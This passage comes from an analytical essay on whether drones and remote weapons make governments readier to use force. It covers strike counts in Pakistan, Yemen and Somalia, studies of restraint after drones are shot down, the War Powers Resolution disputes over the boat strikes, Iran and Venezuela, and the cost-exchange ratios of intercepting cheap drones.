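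The United States kept many of these strikes secret, so researchers count them from news reports, and their totals differ slightly. Mother Jones' *Our Bipartisan Apathy Toward Civilian Drone Deaths* (2012) counts 52 strikes in Pakistan under George W. Bush, while New America, a Washington think tank, counts 48 in *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025). Barack Obama ordered 353. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, counts 54 in his first year, more than in Bush's whole presidency. The campaign peaked in 2010 with 122 strikes and then shrank. New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* (2018) counts only 13 in 2015 and 2016 combined, and the think tank has documented none since mid-2018.

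The United States first struck al-Qaeda in Yemen in November 2002. Just Security's *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* describes a campaign that grew under Obama and peaked in Trump's first term. Airwars lists 126 strikes in Trump's first year. Washington has not acknowledged a strike on al-Qaeda there since 2020, but the strikes seem to have continued. The Yemen Data Project, which collects public evidence about bombing, found 21 reports of American drone strikes between January 2025 and March 2026, according to DeCamp's *Suspected US Drone Strike Kills Alleged al-Qaeda Member in Southeast Yemen* (2026). The article also reports another suspected strike, on a car in September 2026.

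Somalia has had the sharpest recent increase. Strikes rose from 13 in 2016 to 47 in 2018, by New America's count in Defense One (2019), and reached 63 in 2019. Joe Biden's administration launched 48 in four years, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). A US Africa Command spokesperson told Army Times (2026) that it had carried out 10 strikes in 2024 and 124 in 2025. By 1 December 2026 it had announced at least 104 more, almost half of them in the first three months of the year, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), on the campaigning site Antiwar.com. The Somali totals include any strikes by crewed aircraft.

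The United States had armed drones throughout this period, and they kept improving, yet strikes stopped in Pakistan and multiplied in Somalia. A twelvefold rise between 2024 and 2025 is too sudden for technology to explain. The president had changed, and the orders probably had too. Something similar happened in 2017, when the Pentagon lowered the threshold for strikes and let lower levels of command approve them instead of the White House, according to Semafor. Strikes in Somalia almost tripled that year.

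Events on the ground also affect how often governments use force. General Michael Anderson, who leads Africa Command, told Dawan Africa (2026) that strikes increased in 2026 because militants remained active and Somali forces were making progress against them. On his account, the strikes supported a ground war that Somalis were already fighting. American involvement may still have depended on drones, since a president might not have sent pilots or soldiers as often, but strike counts alone can't show that.

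### What would have happened without drones?

Without drones, a government might not attack at all, or it might send commandos, bomb from crewed aircraft or invade. A drone strike is an additional use of force only if the government would not otherwise have attacked. Defenders of drones tend to compare them with bombing or invasion, while critics tend to compare them with not attacking.

Without drones, the United States probably would not have carried out most of its strikes in Pakistan. Pakistan was an American partner with its own air force and nuclear weapons. Years of raids or crewed bombing there would have risked a crisis with its government and the capture of American soldiers. The United States accepted that risk in 2011 to kill Osama bin Laden, but it would hardly have done so hundreds of times to kill less important militants.

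In Somalia, drones replaced other weapons at least some of the time. American special forces had operated there since 2001, but drone strikes began only in June 2011, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia*. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* dates the first known American air strikes of this campaign to 2007, and later attacks also involved gunships, helicopters and cruise missiles. An air campaign is a realistic alternative to drones in Yemen as well. In the spring of 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis, who control much of the country's north, for 53 days.

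An experiment with military officers gives a rough idea of how many drone missions would not happen without drones. For the dissertation *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) asked 78 officers at two US Air Force colleges whether they would advise attacking a factory where a hostile state was developing chemical weapons. Each officer read about a mission by special forces, a crewed bomber or a drone. In every version, the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking the American force and the mission had a moderate chance of success. Only 8% of those who read about special forces would have advised the attack, compared with 31% for the bomber and 63% for the drone.

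Suppose 100 such decisions arose, and any officer willing to send a bomber would also send a drone. A military with bombers would launch 31 missions and one with drones would launch 63, so about half of the drone missions would be additional. If special forces were the only alternative, almost nine in ten drone missions would be additional. If drones doubled the number of missions, each drone mission would have to kill, on average, less than half as many civilians as a bombing raid for total civilian deaths to fall.

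The groups were small, about 26 officers each, so the true share for drones could be anywhere from 43% to 80%. Some officers mentioned cruise missiles, which would also have kept Americans out of danger, but they could not choose one. More than a third refused to launch even with a drone. Some doubted that the drone could destroy the factory, and others feared that a failed attack would provoke the use of chemical weapons.

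Support for the mission did not differ significantly by weapon among 303 members of the public who read the same story. It was between 52% and 61% in every version, and highest for special forces. This fits McDonald and Walsh's finding that people supported drones and ground troops equally when the weather had determined the choice. Officers may respond more strongly than civilians because they feel responsible for the people they send. A third of those in the drone group explained their answer by the low risk to American forces. If this sense of responsibility does explain the difference, drones may remove a restraint inside the armed forces even where public opinion provided little.

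### Cautious and bold presidents

Presidents make the final decisions about using force, with advice from officers. In *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, Macdonald and Schneider (2017) compared Bush and Obama during the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013. They estimated each president's willingness to take risks by classifying the verbs in his public statements, for example as promises or threats. They argue that Obama's caution led him to rely heavily on drones, while Bush accepted more risk and was readier to use crewed aircraft. Drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia rose from about 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

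Two presidents are a small sample, and other things changed between their presidencies. The Reaper entered service only in 2007, so for most of his presidency Bush had far fewer armed drones than Obama did. Macdonald and Schneider accept in *How Will Trump Wage War?* that a greater supply of better drones explains part of the increase. Presidents' public statements may also not reflect their private attitudes, because staff write many of them with an audience in mind.

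If Macdonald and Schneider are right, drones especially appeal to leaders who want to use force but fear losing soldiers. Caverley's argument suggests that a cautious president would remain cautious when machines removed public pressure. But Obama was cautious about casualties, and drones let him act on that caution while attacking more often in places where the United States was not openly at war. Macdonald and Schneider's study explains which weapon a president prefers, but it does not show whether Obama would have sent pilots, sent commandos or done nothing without drones.

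Macdonald and Schneider expected Trump to take more risks than Obama and to use drones together with other forces. Days after taking office in January 2017, Trump approved a raid in Yemen that led to the first combat death of his presidency, that of Navy SEAL William Owens. Weeks later, American forces reportedly carried out 25 strikes there in a single day. Trump's second-term campaign in Somalia has been larger than any before it. A president who takes more risks may therefore order as many strikes as a cautious one, but for different reasons.

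### Other countries with drones

About 100 countries now have military drones, according to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes 2025), an article about Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution*. Researchers could compare how often countries used force before and after they acquired armed drones, using similar countries that acquired none as a comparison group. Cause and effect would be hard to separate, as in Caverley's data on military spending, because governments may buy weapons for wars they already expect to fight. Secrecy would also make the comparison difficult. In his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg relied on experiments and case studies because he considered the public data on drone operations too thin for large statistical comparisons.

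One of Lin-Greenberg's cases comes close to a before-and-after test. Iran rarely violated Pakistan's airspace before it expanded its drone fleet, although it had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could have flown there. In June 2017, Pakistani fighter jets shot down an Iranian drone on a spying mission deep inside Pakistan, one of several such incursions that year. Lin-Greenberg suggests that drones made Iran willing to fly missions it would not have risked with pilots. But these flights gathered intelligence, and a government may be much slower to start bombing a neighbour than to spy on it.

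The United Arab Emirates more closely fits the rich autocracy with few soldiers to spare. An investigation by *The Guardian*, which DeCamp summarises, found that the UAE has secretly carried out drone strikes in northeastern Somalia from a base it shares with American forces. Sources told the newspaper that one strike, in November 2026, killed two men who were collecting frankincense. But according to the Yemen Data Project, the UAE had already helped lead the long air war in Yemen that Saudi Arabia began in 2015. It therefore did not need drones to intervene abroad, though they may have made it easier to do so in secret.

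Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make leaders willing to use force in more situations, which he regards as a moral hazard. He also thinks the resulting clashes are less likely to grow into wars. This claim depends on how governments react when someone shoots down one of their drones.

### When someone shoots down a drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, moved warships into the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. Lin-Greenberg (2022) uses this contrast in *Wargame of Drones* to introduce what he calls remote-controlled restraint, the idea that a government reacts less strongly to losing a machine than to losing a crew.

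The clearest American example dates from June 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth $130 million. War already seemed possible because Trump had recently withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran. But Trump stressed that there was "nobody in the drone", and the United States responded with a cyberattack and no air strikes. The World (2022) attributes this restraint to the lack of a crew. A war with Iran would have been dangerous even if the aircraft had carried a crew, however, so the lack of one may not fully explain the restraint.

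In 1995, Americans paid much more attention to the loss of a piloted aircraft over Bosnia than to the loss of a drone, but neither loss started a war. In June, Bosnian Serb forces shot down an American F-16 fighter. Its pilot, Scott O'Grady, hid in the woods for six days until US Marines rescued him, and he came home a celebrity. When Serb forces shot down a Predator drone in August, few Americans noticed. NATO began its large bombing campaign against the Bosnian Serbs at the end of August, after they had massacred thousands of people at Srebrenica and shelled a market in Sarajevo.

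Real incidents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having a crew on board, so Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which only the aircraft changed. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the same crisis, in which a fictional country had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people on board had died.

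*Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) describes wargames in which all three teams that lost a crew proposed air strikes, and most of them also wanted to send troops into enemy territory to recover the bodies. None of the teams that lost a drone proposed air strikes. They suggested diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border.

Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistical conclusions. Still, if three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever they lost, the chance that these would be exactly the three whose crews died is 1 in 35. The bigger problem is realism, because the players faced a fictional enemy that never responded and, as officers, did not have to worry about elections. A president might retaliate for a lost drone to avoid looking weak, or might hold back after losing a pilot for fear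 of a larger war.

*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a 2016 CNAS survey, covers more of the chain of events. It asked 259 Americans, recruited online and not nationally representative, about a territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. The last question was whether to shoot down the next military aircraft the other country sent, with or without a crew.

| Share who approved | Drones | Crewed aircraft |
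|---|---|---|
| Sending aircraft into the disputed territory | 52% | 42% |
| Shooting down the other country's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| Retaliating after losing an aircraft | 23% | 64% |

If governments took each step with these probabilities and every attempt to shoot down an aircraft succeeded, a dispute would lead to a lost drone 37% of the time and to a lost crewed aircraft 19% of the time. Drones would therefore about double the number of incidents. They would make retaliation only slightly rarer, at 9% of disputes instead of 12%, even though governments would retaliate after 23% of drone losses and 64% of crewed aircraft losses. Public approval is a poor measure of what governments will do, so the calculation only shows how the effects can offset each other.

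The 656 experts CNAS surveyed, nearly half of whom had served in the military, gave similar answers about retaliation. Among 263 Indians recruited online, the difference was not significant, because many more of them would retaliate for a lost drone. CNAS suggests that frequent clashes in Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, may seem more normal to people who live with them. If so, American restraint over lost drones may not be typical of other countries.

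Lin-Greenberg's theory of restraint applies to drones that replace crewed aircraft during a crisis. If a government would have sent nothing without drones, sending one adds a risk, even if small, that it will be shot down and the government will retaliate. He also expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, especially from countries with few drones to spare.

A weak state benefits if a stronger one does not retaliate every time it loses a drone. But Lin-Greenberg's experiments concern the anger of states that lose unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, so they provide little evidence about strikes that kill people. A government or militant group whose members die in a strike has the same reason for revenge whether or not the aircraft had a pilot.

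### Cheap strikes and long campaigns

A drone campaign can continue for years even if it achieves little. In the bargaining model, a strike with a 5% chance of success is worth ordering if it costs less than 5% of the value of success. If the strike fails, another is worth ordering the next month for the same reason.

The United States has struck al-Qaeda in Yemen on and off for more than 23 years. In 2012 Jeh Johnson, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, predicted a "tipping point" at which the group would have lost so many leaders that it could no longer attack the United States. No American government has declared that this point has come. Airwars' *US Forces in Yemen* concludes that Obama's campaign suppressed the group without destroying it.

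The strikes may still have weakened the Yemeni branch of al-Qaeda, which tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 and later plotted other attacks on aircraft. Just Security judges that the group's ability to attack abroad has probably declined a great deal since 2012, partly because air strikes killed its leaders, but also because of Yemen's civil war, competition from the Islamic State and better security in the West. Because these happened together, nobody can say how much of the decline the strikes caused, or how far the group would recover if they stopped.

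Al-Shabaab, the al-Qaeda affiliate that is the main target of American strikes in Somalia, still holds territory after nearly two decades of attacks. Semafor points out that Africa Command no longer gives reporters casualty estimates. This makes it harder to judge what the strikes accomplish and to detect mistakes. In September 2025 the command said it had killed an al-Shabaab weapons dealer near Badhan. Other reports identified the man as a clan elder who had worked to prevent terrorism, and a criminal investigation concluded that he was not a member of al-Shabaab.

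A mistaken strike can create new enemies, and a government that suffers little from its own campaign may be slow to notice. Such campaigns can still end. American strikes in Pakistan stopped in 2018 after more than 400 attacks, although the United States still had the drones. In Yemen, American strikes became much rarer but did not stop. Washington does not admit to the recent ones, so it has not had to explain to voters what they are for.

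## Have remote weapons loosened legal control over going to war?

Voters can hardly judge strikes that their government does not admit to, but Congress is also supposed to act as a check. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without a declaration. In 1973, near the end of the Vietnam War, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto to regain some control. The Obama and Trump administrations have since argued that the law's time limit does not cover attacks in which Americans face little danger.

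### The 60-day clock

A president who sends armed forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where they are clearly about to face them, must tell Congress within 48 hours. The president must stop using those forces within 60 days of that report unless Congress has declared war or authorised the operation. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, explains that a president can take up to 30 more days only if the safety of the troops requires it during a withdrawal.

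The War Powers Resolution's time limit on military action can run out without a vote in Congress. This matters more now than it did in 1973, when the law also let a simple majority in both chambers order a withdrawal without the president's signature. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling on a different law convinced most lawyers that such orders are unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, so it may need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a war. According to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026), this inverts the Constitution's design, in which a president needs a majority in Congress to go to war.

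The law does not define "hostilities". In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that the word meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. This definition predates the armed Predator drone by a quarter of a century, and it might not cover an attack on people who cannot shoot back.

### Libya, 2011

The United States began bombing Libya in March 2011, and the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities without congressional approval ran out in May. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions normally bind the executive branch, thought the operation had to stop. The Obama administration decided it could continue because it no longer amounted to hostilities.

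Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* sets out the four grounds for this decision. American forces had a limited, supporting role in a NATO mission that the UN Security Council had approved. They faced little danger, partly because there were no ground troops. The lack of ground troops also made escalation unlikely. The United States was using limited means, mainly attacks on air defences and some Predator strikes. So the safety of American forces was one of four grounds, and that ground applied to piloted aircraft as well as drones.

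Many in Congress rejected the Obama administration's argument that the Libyan operations were not hostilities. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a bill declaring that the operations, including the drone strikes, were hostilities. The Republican Speaker of the House, John Boehner, warned Obama that he would be breaking the law unless he got authorisation or withdrew. Neither stopped the campaign, which lasted until October.

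### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the US military bombed a small boat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people whom the Trump administration accused of smuggling drugs. Harrison (2026), in *The Boat Strikes Aren’t Part of a War. They’re Murder*, recounts that a drone circled back after the first strike. Lawmakers who saw the footage described two survivors clinging to the wreckage, and a second strike hit them. Trump reported the attack to Congress on 4 September, which set a deadline of 3 November under the War Powers Resolution. By 2 November the United States had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people.

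Shortly before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. The Daily Herald's *Trump administration tells Congress war law doesn’t apply to cartel strikes* quotes a senior official's explanation that the law concerned "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way", and that drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, "at distances too far away" for the boats' crews to endanger Americans.

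This argument goes further than Obama's. The boat strikes had no UN mandate and supported no allied mission, so the argument rests only on the safety of American personnel. Brian Finucane, who advised the State Department on the War Powers Resolution under Obama and in Trump's first term, told the newspaper that this reasoning would exempt from the resolution any attack with drones or other long-range weapons on people who cannot shoot back.

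The strikes continued, and Harrison counts 67 of them and at least 223 deaths by late August 2026. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) gives the toll for the first full year. In September the total reached at least 231 deaths in 69 strikes (CBS News, *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean*, 2026). A strike in early October killed four more people (CBS News, *Another U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat kills 4, SOUTHCOM says*, 2026), bringing the total to at least 235 deaths in 70 strikes. More than 70% of these deaths came after the 60 days had run out.

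The administration has not published its full legal reasoning. In a court filing in May 2026, the U.S. government (2026) argued that presidential privilege protected the entire legal memorandum. Members of Congress have seen it, and they split along party lines over whether it was persuasive, according to Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?*

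### Did Congress only want to protect soldiers?

Critics of the argument that the boat strikes are not "hostilities" cite a 1973 House committee report on the War Powers Resolution. It explains that the drafters replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they wanted a somewhat broader term, one that would cover a confrontation in which nobody had fired a shot but there was a clear danger of armed conflict. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* (2025) reports that the administration had told Congress the United States was in an armed conflict with the drug cartels. If "hostilities" is the broader term, the government cannot be in an armed conflict without also being in hostilities.

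The drafters of the War Powers Resolution were reacting partly to Nixon's bombing of Cambodia in 1973. Representative Clement Zablocki, one of the law's main authors, said the administration's arrogance about the bombing helped the law to pass. It would be odd if the law did not apply to air strikes. But the bombers over Cambodia had crews, so this history does not show how Congress would have viewed attacks that put no American at risk.

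More broadly, the drafters wanted to prevent a president from taking the country to war without Congress's consent, or even its knowledge. An attack that is safe for the attacker can still provoke retaliation and kill many foreigners. The Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group, argues in *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of “Hostilities”* (2026) that the Constitution's framers left the president a limited power to defend the country, and that this power does not grow when an attack is unlikely to harm American troops.

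Earlier presidents also reported long-range strikes to Congress. Bill Clinton did so after firing cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama after attacking Houthi radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump after striking the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018. Finucane says the government considered the 2016, 2017 and 2018 attacks to be hostilities under the law.

These precedents are better evidence about the duty to report than about the 60-day limit. All of the attacks ended long before 60 days had passed, so no president had to stop one to meet the limit. Presidents also tend to write that they are reporting "consistent with" the resolution, without naming the provision that starts the 60-day count. Trump's letter of September 2025 used the same phrase.

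Still, that letter seems to have been more than a courtesy. Without hostilities, the law requires a report only when troops equipped for combat enter a foreign country or when their number there grows substantially, and the September strike at sea involved neither. The administration therefore seems to have treated a strike on a boat as hostilities in September but the same kind of strike as something else in November.

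The law's text gives the administration some support. It refers to "introducing" armed forces into hostilities and allows the 30-day extension only for the troops' safety, which suggests that Congress was thinking of people in danger. But the committee report suggests that danger to Americans was not Congress's only concern.

### Restarting the clock

Presidents have found several other ways round the 60 days, most of which do not require their forces to be safe.

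| Argument | Example | Danger to Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Each clash is a separate event with its own clock | Fighting with Iran in the Persian Gulf, 1987–88 | Ships' crews within reach of mines and missiles |
| The forces were already there, so nobody "introduced" them into hostilities | Defence of shipping against the Houthis, 2024 | Ships' crews within reach of missiles and drones |
| An earlier law authorises the attacks | Islamic State, from late 2014 | Pilots over hostile territory |
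| A ceasefire has ended the hostilities | Iran, 2026 | 13 dead by early May |

Finucane calls the practice of dividing a campaign into separate events "salami slicing". The Reagan administration started it in the Gulf, where it reported clashes one by one over at least ten months and sometimes added that it considered the matter closed. The Biden administration did much the same with its strikes on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria from October 2023. Drones suit this approach because a campaign of occasional strikes is easy to present as unconnected events.

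Many of the drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia did not raise this question, because presidents justified them under a 2001 law that authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. The government has stretched that law to cover groups that did not exist when it passed. Congress had effectively given up control over these campaigns before most of the drones were built.

In the 2026 war with Iran, the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock ran from Trump's report of 2 March to 1 May. That day, Trump told Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since a ceasefire on 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated", according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already suggested that a ceasefire could "pause or stop" the clock. Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026)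 reported that the administration planned to reset the clock if fighting resumed.

The ceasefire was far from complete. The US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April a destroyer disabled an Iranian ship with gunfire before Marines seized it. According to a letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), the blockade itself counted as hostilities. In early May Iranian forces attacked Americans protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States bombed the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas. According to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026), an American official said that this did not restart the war.

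On 19 May the Senate voted 50 to 47 to bring a resolution on withdrawal out of committee (Anderson, *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, 2026). In July Trump formally told Congress that military action had restarted (CBS News, *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*, 2026). A new War Powers clock starting in July would have run out in September. The administration was still fighting the war in late November, when Anderson noted in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026) that even the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would not give them enough votes to override a veto.

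### Soldiers on the ground in Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 American special forces flew into Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to the United States for trial. Gaiser had approved the plan in an Office of Legal Counsel memo dated 23 December. The memo mainly addresses a different legal test from the one in the War Powers Resolution. The office holds that a president can use force without Congress if the operation serves an important national interest and falls short of "war in the constitutional sense". To decide whether an operation falls short of war, government lawyers consider its likely scale and length, including the risk of casualties and escalation.

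If danger to Americans were the deciding issue, the US operation to remove Maduro should have gone to Congress. The lawyers assumed that as many as 200 armed guards might protect him, according to AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Was Primed To Destroy Three Venezuelan Airfields* (2026) reports that up to 75 anti-aircraft sites might lie along the route. In their memo, the lawyers acknowledge that their office has consistently regarded ground troops as fundamentally different from air strikes.

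It nevertheless concludes that "even the full loss of the strike force" would probably not amount to a constitutional war, and compares that loss with the 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam. The force on the ground numbered about 200, so the lawyers were prepared to accept roughly eleven times the 18 American deaths in Mogadishu. The raid wounded at least seven Americans and killed an estimated 75 to 100 people.

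The lawyers also had to consider whether heavy losses might draw the United States into a longer war. They wrote that they could not speculate about how the president would respond, and they relied on assurances that nobody had a contingency plan for a sustained operation or an occupation. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* objects that this rewards a government for not planning. In 2018, the office had counted the military's plans to limit casualties and escalation as a reason to approve the strikes in Syria.

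The memo also shows how approval of low-risk attacks can help justify riskier ones. Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, complains that at key points the memo cites the office's earlier opinions, especially those on Libya and Syria, instead of the Constitution or court rulings. In Libya, the office had approved bombing that did not prepare for a ground invasion. In Haiti in 1994, it had approved ground troops partly because no bombing would come first. The memo used both opinions to support the Venezuela plan, which combined bombing with ground troops.

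### Britain and Germany

British governments can use force without a vote in Parliament, because ministers exercise this power on behalf of the Crown. Since the House of Commons voted on the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a convention has developed that MPs should have a chance to debate military action. The *Cabinet Manual* (2011), an official guide to how the government works, says they should have this chance "before troops were committed", except in an emergency. A minister could argue that the convention does not cover drone strikes, because they commit no troops.

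In practice, the convention has covered some air attacks. In August 2013 the government asked MPs to support, in principle, strikes on Syria over its use of chemical weapons, without sending ground troops. MPs refused by 285 votes to 272. A year later they approved air strikes against the Islamic State in Iraq, but not in Syria.

In August 2015 an RAF drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State, in the Syrian city of Raqqa, without a prior vote by MPs. The prime minister, David Cameron, told them 17 days later. He justified the strike as self-defence and did not argue that drones were exempt from the convention that MPs vote before military action. Later governments also skipped a vote before using crewed aircraft against Syria in 2018 and the Houthis in 2024, and ministers mainly cited the need for speed and secrecy. Ministers hardly need a special argument about drones,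 because the convention depends on the government's willingness to follow it.

German law is stricter. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag, the national parliament, must approve armed deployments abroad. A 2005 law requires this approval whenever soldiers are involved in an armed operation or are likely to be. In 2008 the court held that the government should have sought approval for German crews to serve on unarmed NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war. By that standard, a soldier steering an armed drone from a base in Germany would probably count as involved, even if the soldier was in no danger.

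### How much do the weapons matter?

The claim that attacks are not hostilities when the attacker's forces face little danger does not depend on drones. Clinton could have made it about his 1998 cruise missile strikes, but he reported them. Crewed aircraft could also have sunk the drug boats with little danger to their pilots. Drones do make it easier to keep up such attacks for months, and a president needs a way around the 60-day limit only if a campaign lasts longer than that.

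The argument also gives the government a stronger case that it does not need Congress when the people it attacks are less able to shoot back. Iran could kill Americans, so the administration relied on the ceasefire instead. Anderson thinks it could still use the Libya argument, but he finds that hard to reconcile with the scale of the war.

Remote weapons therefore loosen the law somewhat for long campaigns against people who cannot defend themselves. But they do not seem to be the main reason the law restrains presidents so little. When Americans were in danger, in the Gulf in the 1980s, in Caracas and in the war with Iran, the government found other legal arguments. It would probably have found one for the boat strikes too if they had required pilots.

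Presidents can rely on weak arguments because courts rarely test them. Judges have dismissed lawsuits over the 60-day limit without deciding who was right, often because the plaintiffs could not show that the war had harmed them personally. Anderson notes that soldiers have the clearest right to sue, and that during the Vietnam War courts consistently let those facing deployment challenge the war's legality. When a government sends machines instead, fewer soldiers have a reason to go to court. This legal effect of automation may outlast any definition of hostilities.

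Congress could write its own definition of "hostilities", as the bipartisan National Security Powers Act proposed, and include attacks that pose no risk to Americans. That would defeat the argument for the boat strikes, but not the claim that a ceasefire had stopped the time limit from running. Reformers also want funding to end automatically when the limit expires, so that a president could not continue while lawyers argue. Congress would probably have to override a veto to enact either change.

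## Can weak states and armed groups raise the cost again?

The argument that the boat strikes are not "hostilities" applies only when the targets cannot shoot back, and many weak states and armed groups now can. The engines, satellite navigation and software that let rich states fight from a distance are also on sale to their opponents, who can use them to hit an airport or a refinery a thousand kilometres away. If this retaliation does enough damage, it could cancel out what the attacker saves by keeping its soldiers at home, and war would again become much less likely in the bargaining example.

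### What it costs to stop a cheap drone

The best-known of these weapons is Iran's Shahed-136, the drone that the American LUCAS copies. It has a fibreglass body, an autopilot and a 50-horsepower engine similar to a small motorcycle's, according to Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026), and can carry a 40-kilogram warhead 2,000 kilometres. The basic model has no camera, so it suits fixed targets better than moving ones. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) puts its price at $20,000 to $50,000. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* uses a figure of $35,000.

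The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop a weapon, divided by what the attacker spent on it. The PAC-3 MSE, an advanced missile for the Patriot air-defence system, costs about $4 million, according to Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*. If a crew fires one at a $35,000 drone, the ratio is

4,000,000 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 114

A $4 million missile would cost 200 times as much as a $20,000 drone and 80 times as much as a $50,000 one. Crews often fire two missiles at a target to be safe, which doubles the ratio. Cheaper interceptors greatly reduce it. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the price of the Merops interceptor drone, which Ukraine uses against Shaheds, and Just Security gives the price of the Sting, a smaller Ukrainian model.

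| Interceptor | Price | Ratio against a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE missile | $4 million | about 114 |
| AIM-9X missile, fired from the ground | just over $1 million | about 29 |
| Merops drone | under $20,000 | under 0.6 |
| Sting drone | $2,500 | about 0.07 |

Even if a defender needed five Stings to bring down one drone, the ratio would be only about 0.36.

### Why the ratio misleads

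Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defence officer, argues for Modern War Institute that a defender should compare the price of an interceptor with the damage it prevents. He gives the example of a $2.5 billion destroyer. If a $4 million missile never missed, it would be worth firing at any drone with more than a 1 in 625 chance of sinking the ship, even before counting the lives of the crew. Firing the same missile at the same drone to save a $1 million warehouse would waste $3 million, although the cost-exchange ratio is identical.

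The ratio also leaves out the drones that fail. CSIS found that about 90% of the Shahed-type drones Russia launched at Ukraine up to December 2024 never reached their targets. Russia therefore spent about $350,000 on drones per target hit, compared with about $1 million for its most cost-effective missile. Such an attack pays off when the average hit does more than $350,000 of damage.

The supply of interceptors can matter more than their price. Lockheed Martin built about 600 PAC-3 missiles in a year, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months, according to Just Security. A defender with nothing cheaper to fire could use up a year's production on 600 drones that cost the attacker only $21 million. Those missiles would not be available against ballistic missiles, which cheap interceptors cannot stop.

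A rich defender can reduce the number of drones it has to shoot down by attacking their launchers. Mitchell points out that the sensors that track incoming weapons also reveal where they came from. Attacking launchers works better against large missile launchers than against a truck that a few people can fire a drone from and leave behind.

Finally, rich states can afford a bad cost ratio for a long time. The American economy is more than a thousand times the size of Yemen's, so the United States could spend a hundred dollars for every dollar the Houthis spend and still use a smaller share of its economy. Rich states can also reverse the ratio. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in May 2026 that the United States had "flipped the cost curve" by attacking Iran with cheap American drones, which Iran had to stop with more expensive weapons (Washington Examiner, *US has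 'flipped the cost curve' in countering Iranian drones*). Iran's drones have also become more expensive, according to Janes. Cooper described some with jet engines and advanced sensors, so attackers may lose part of their price advantage as defences improve.

### The Houthis against the United States

The Houthis, who hold Yemen's capital, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023, saying they were supporting Palestinians in Gaza. By January 2025 they had attacked more than 100 merchant ships, sunk two and killed four sailors, according to AP's *What to know about Yemen's Houthi rebels* (2025). Traffic fell to less than half its normal level as companies sent their ships around Africa. The Yemen specialist Gregory Johnsen reports in CTC Sentinel (2025) that the price of shipping a 40-foot container rose from about $1,500 to between $4,000 and $6,000. Consumers paid most of the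 increase.

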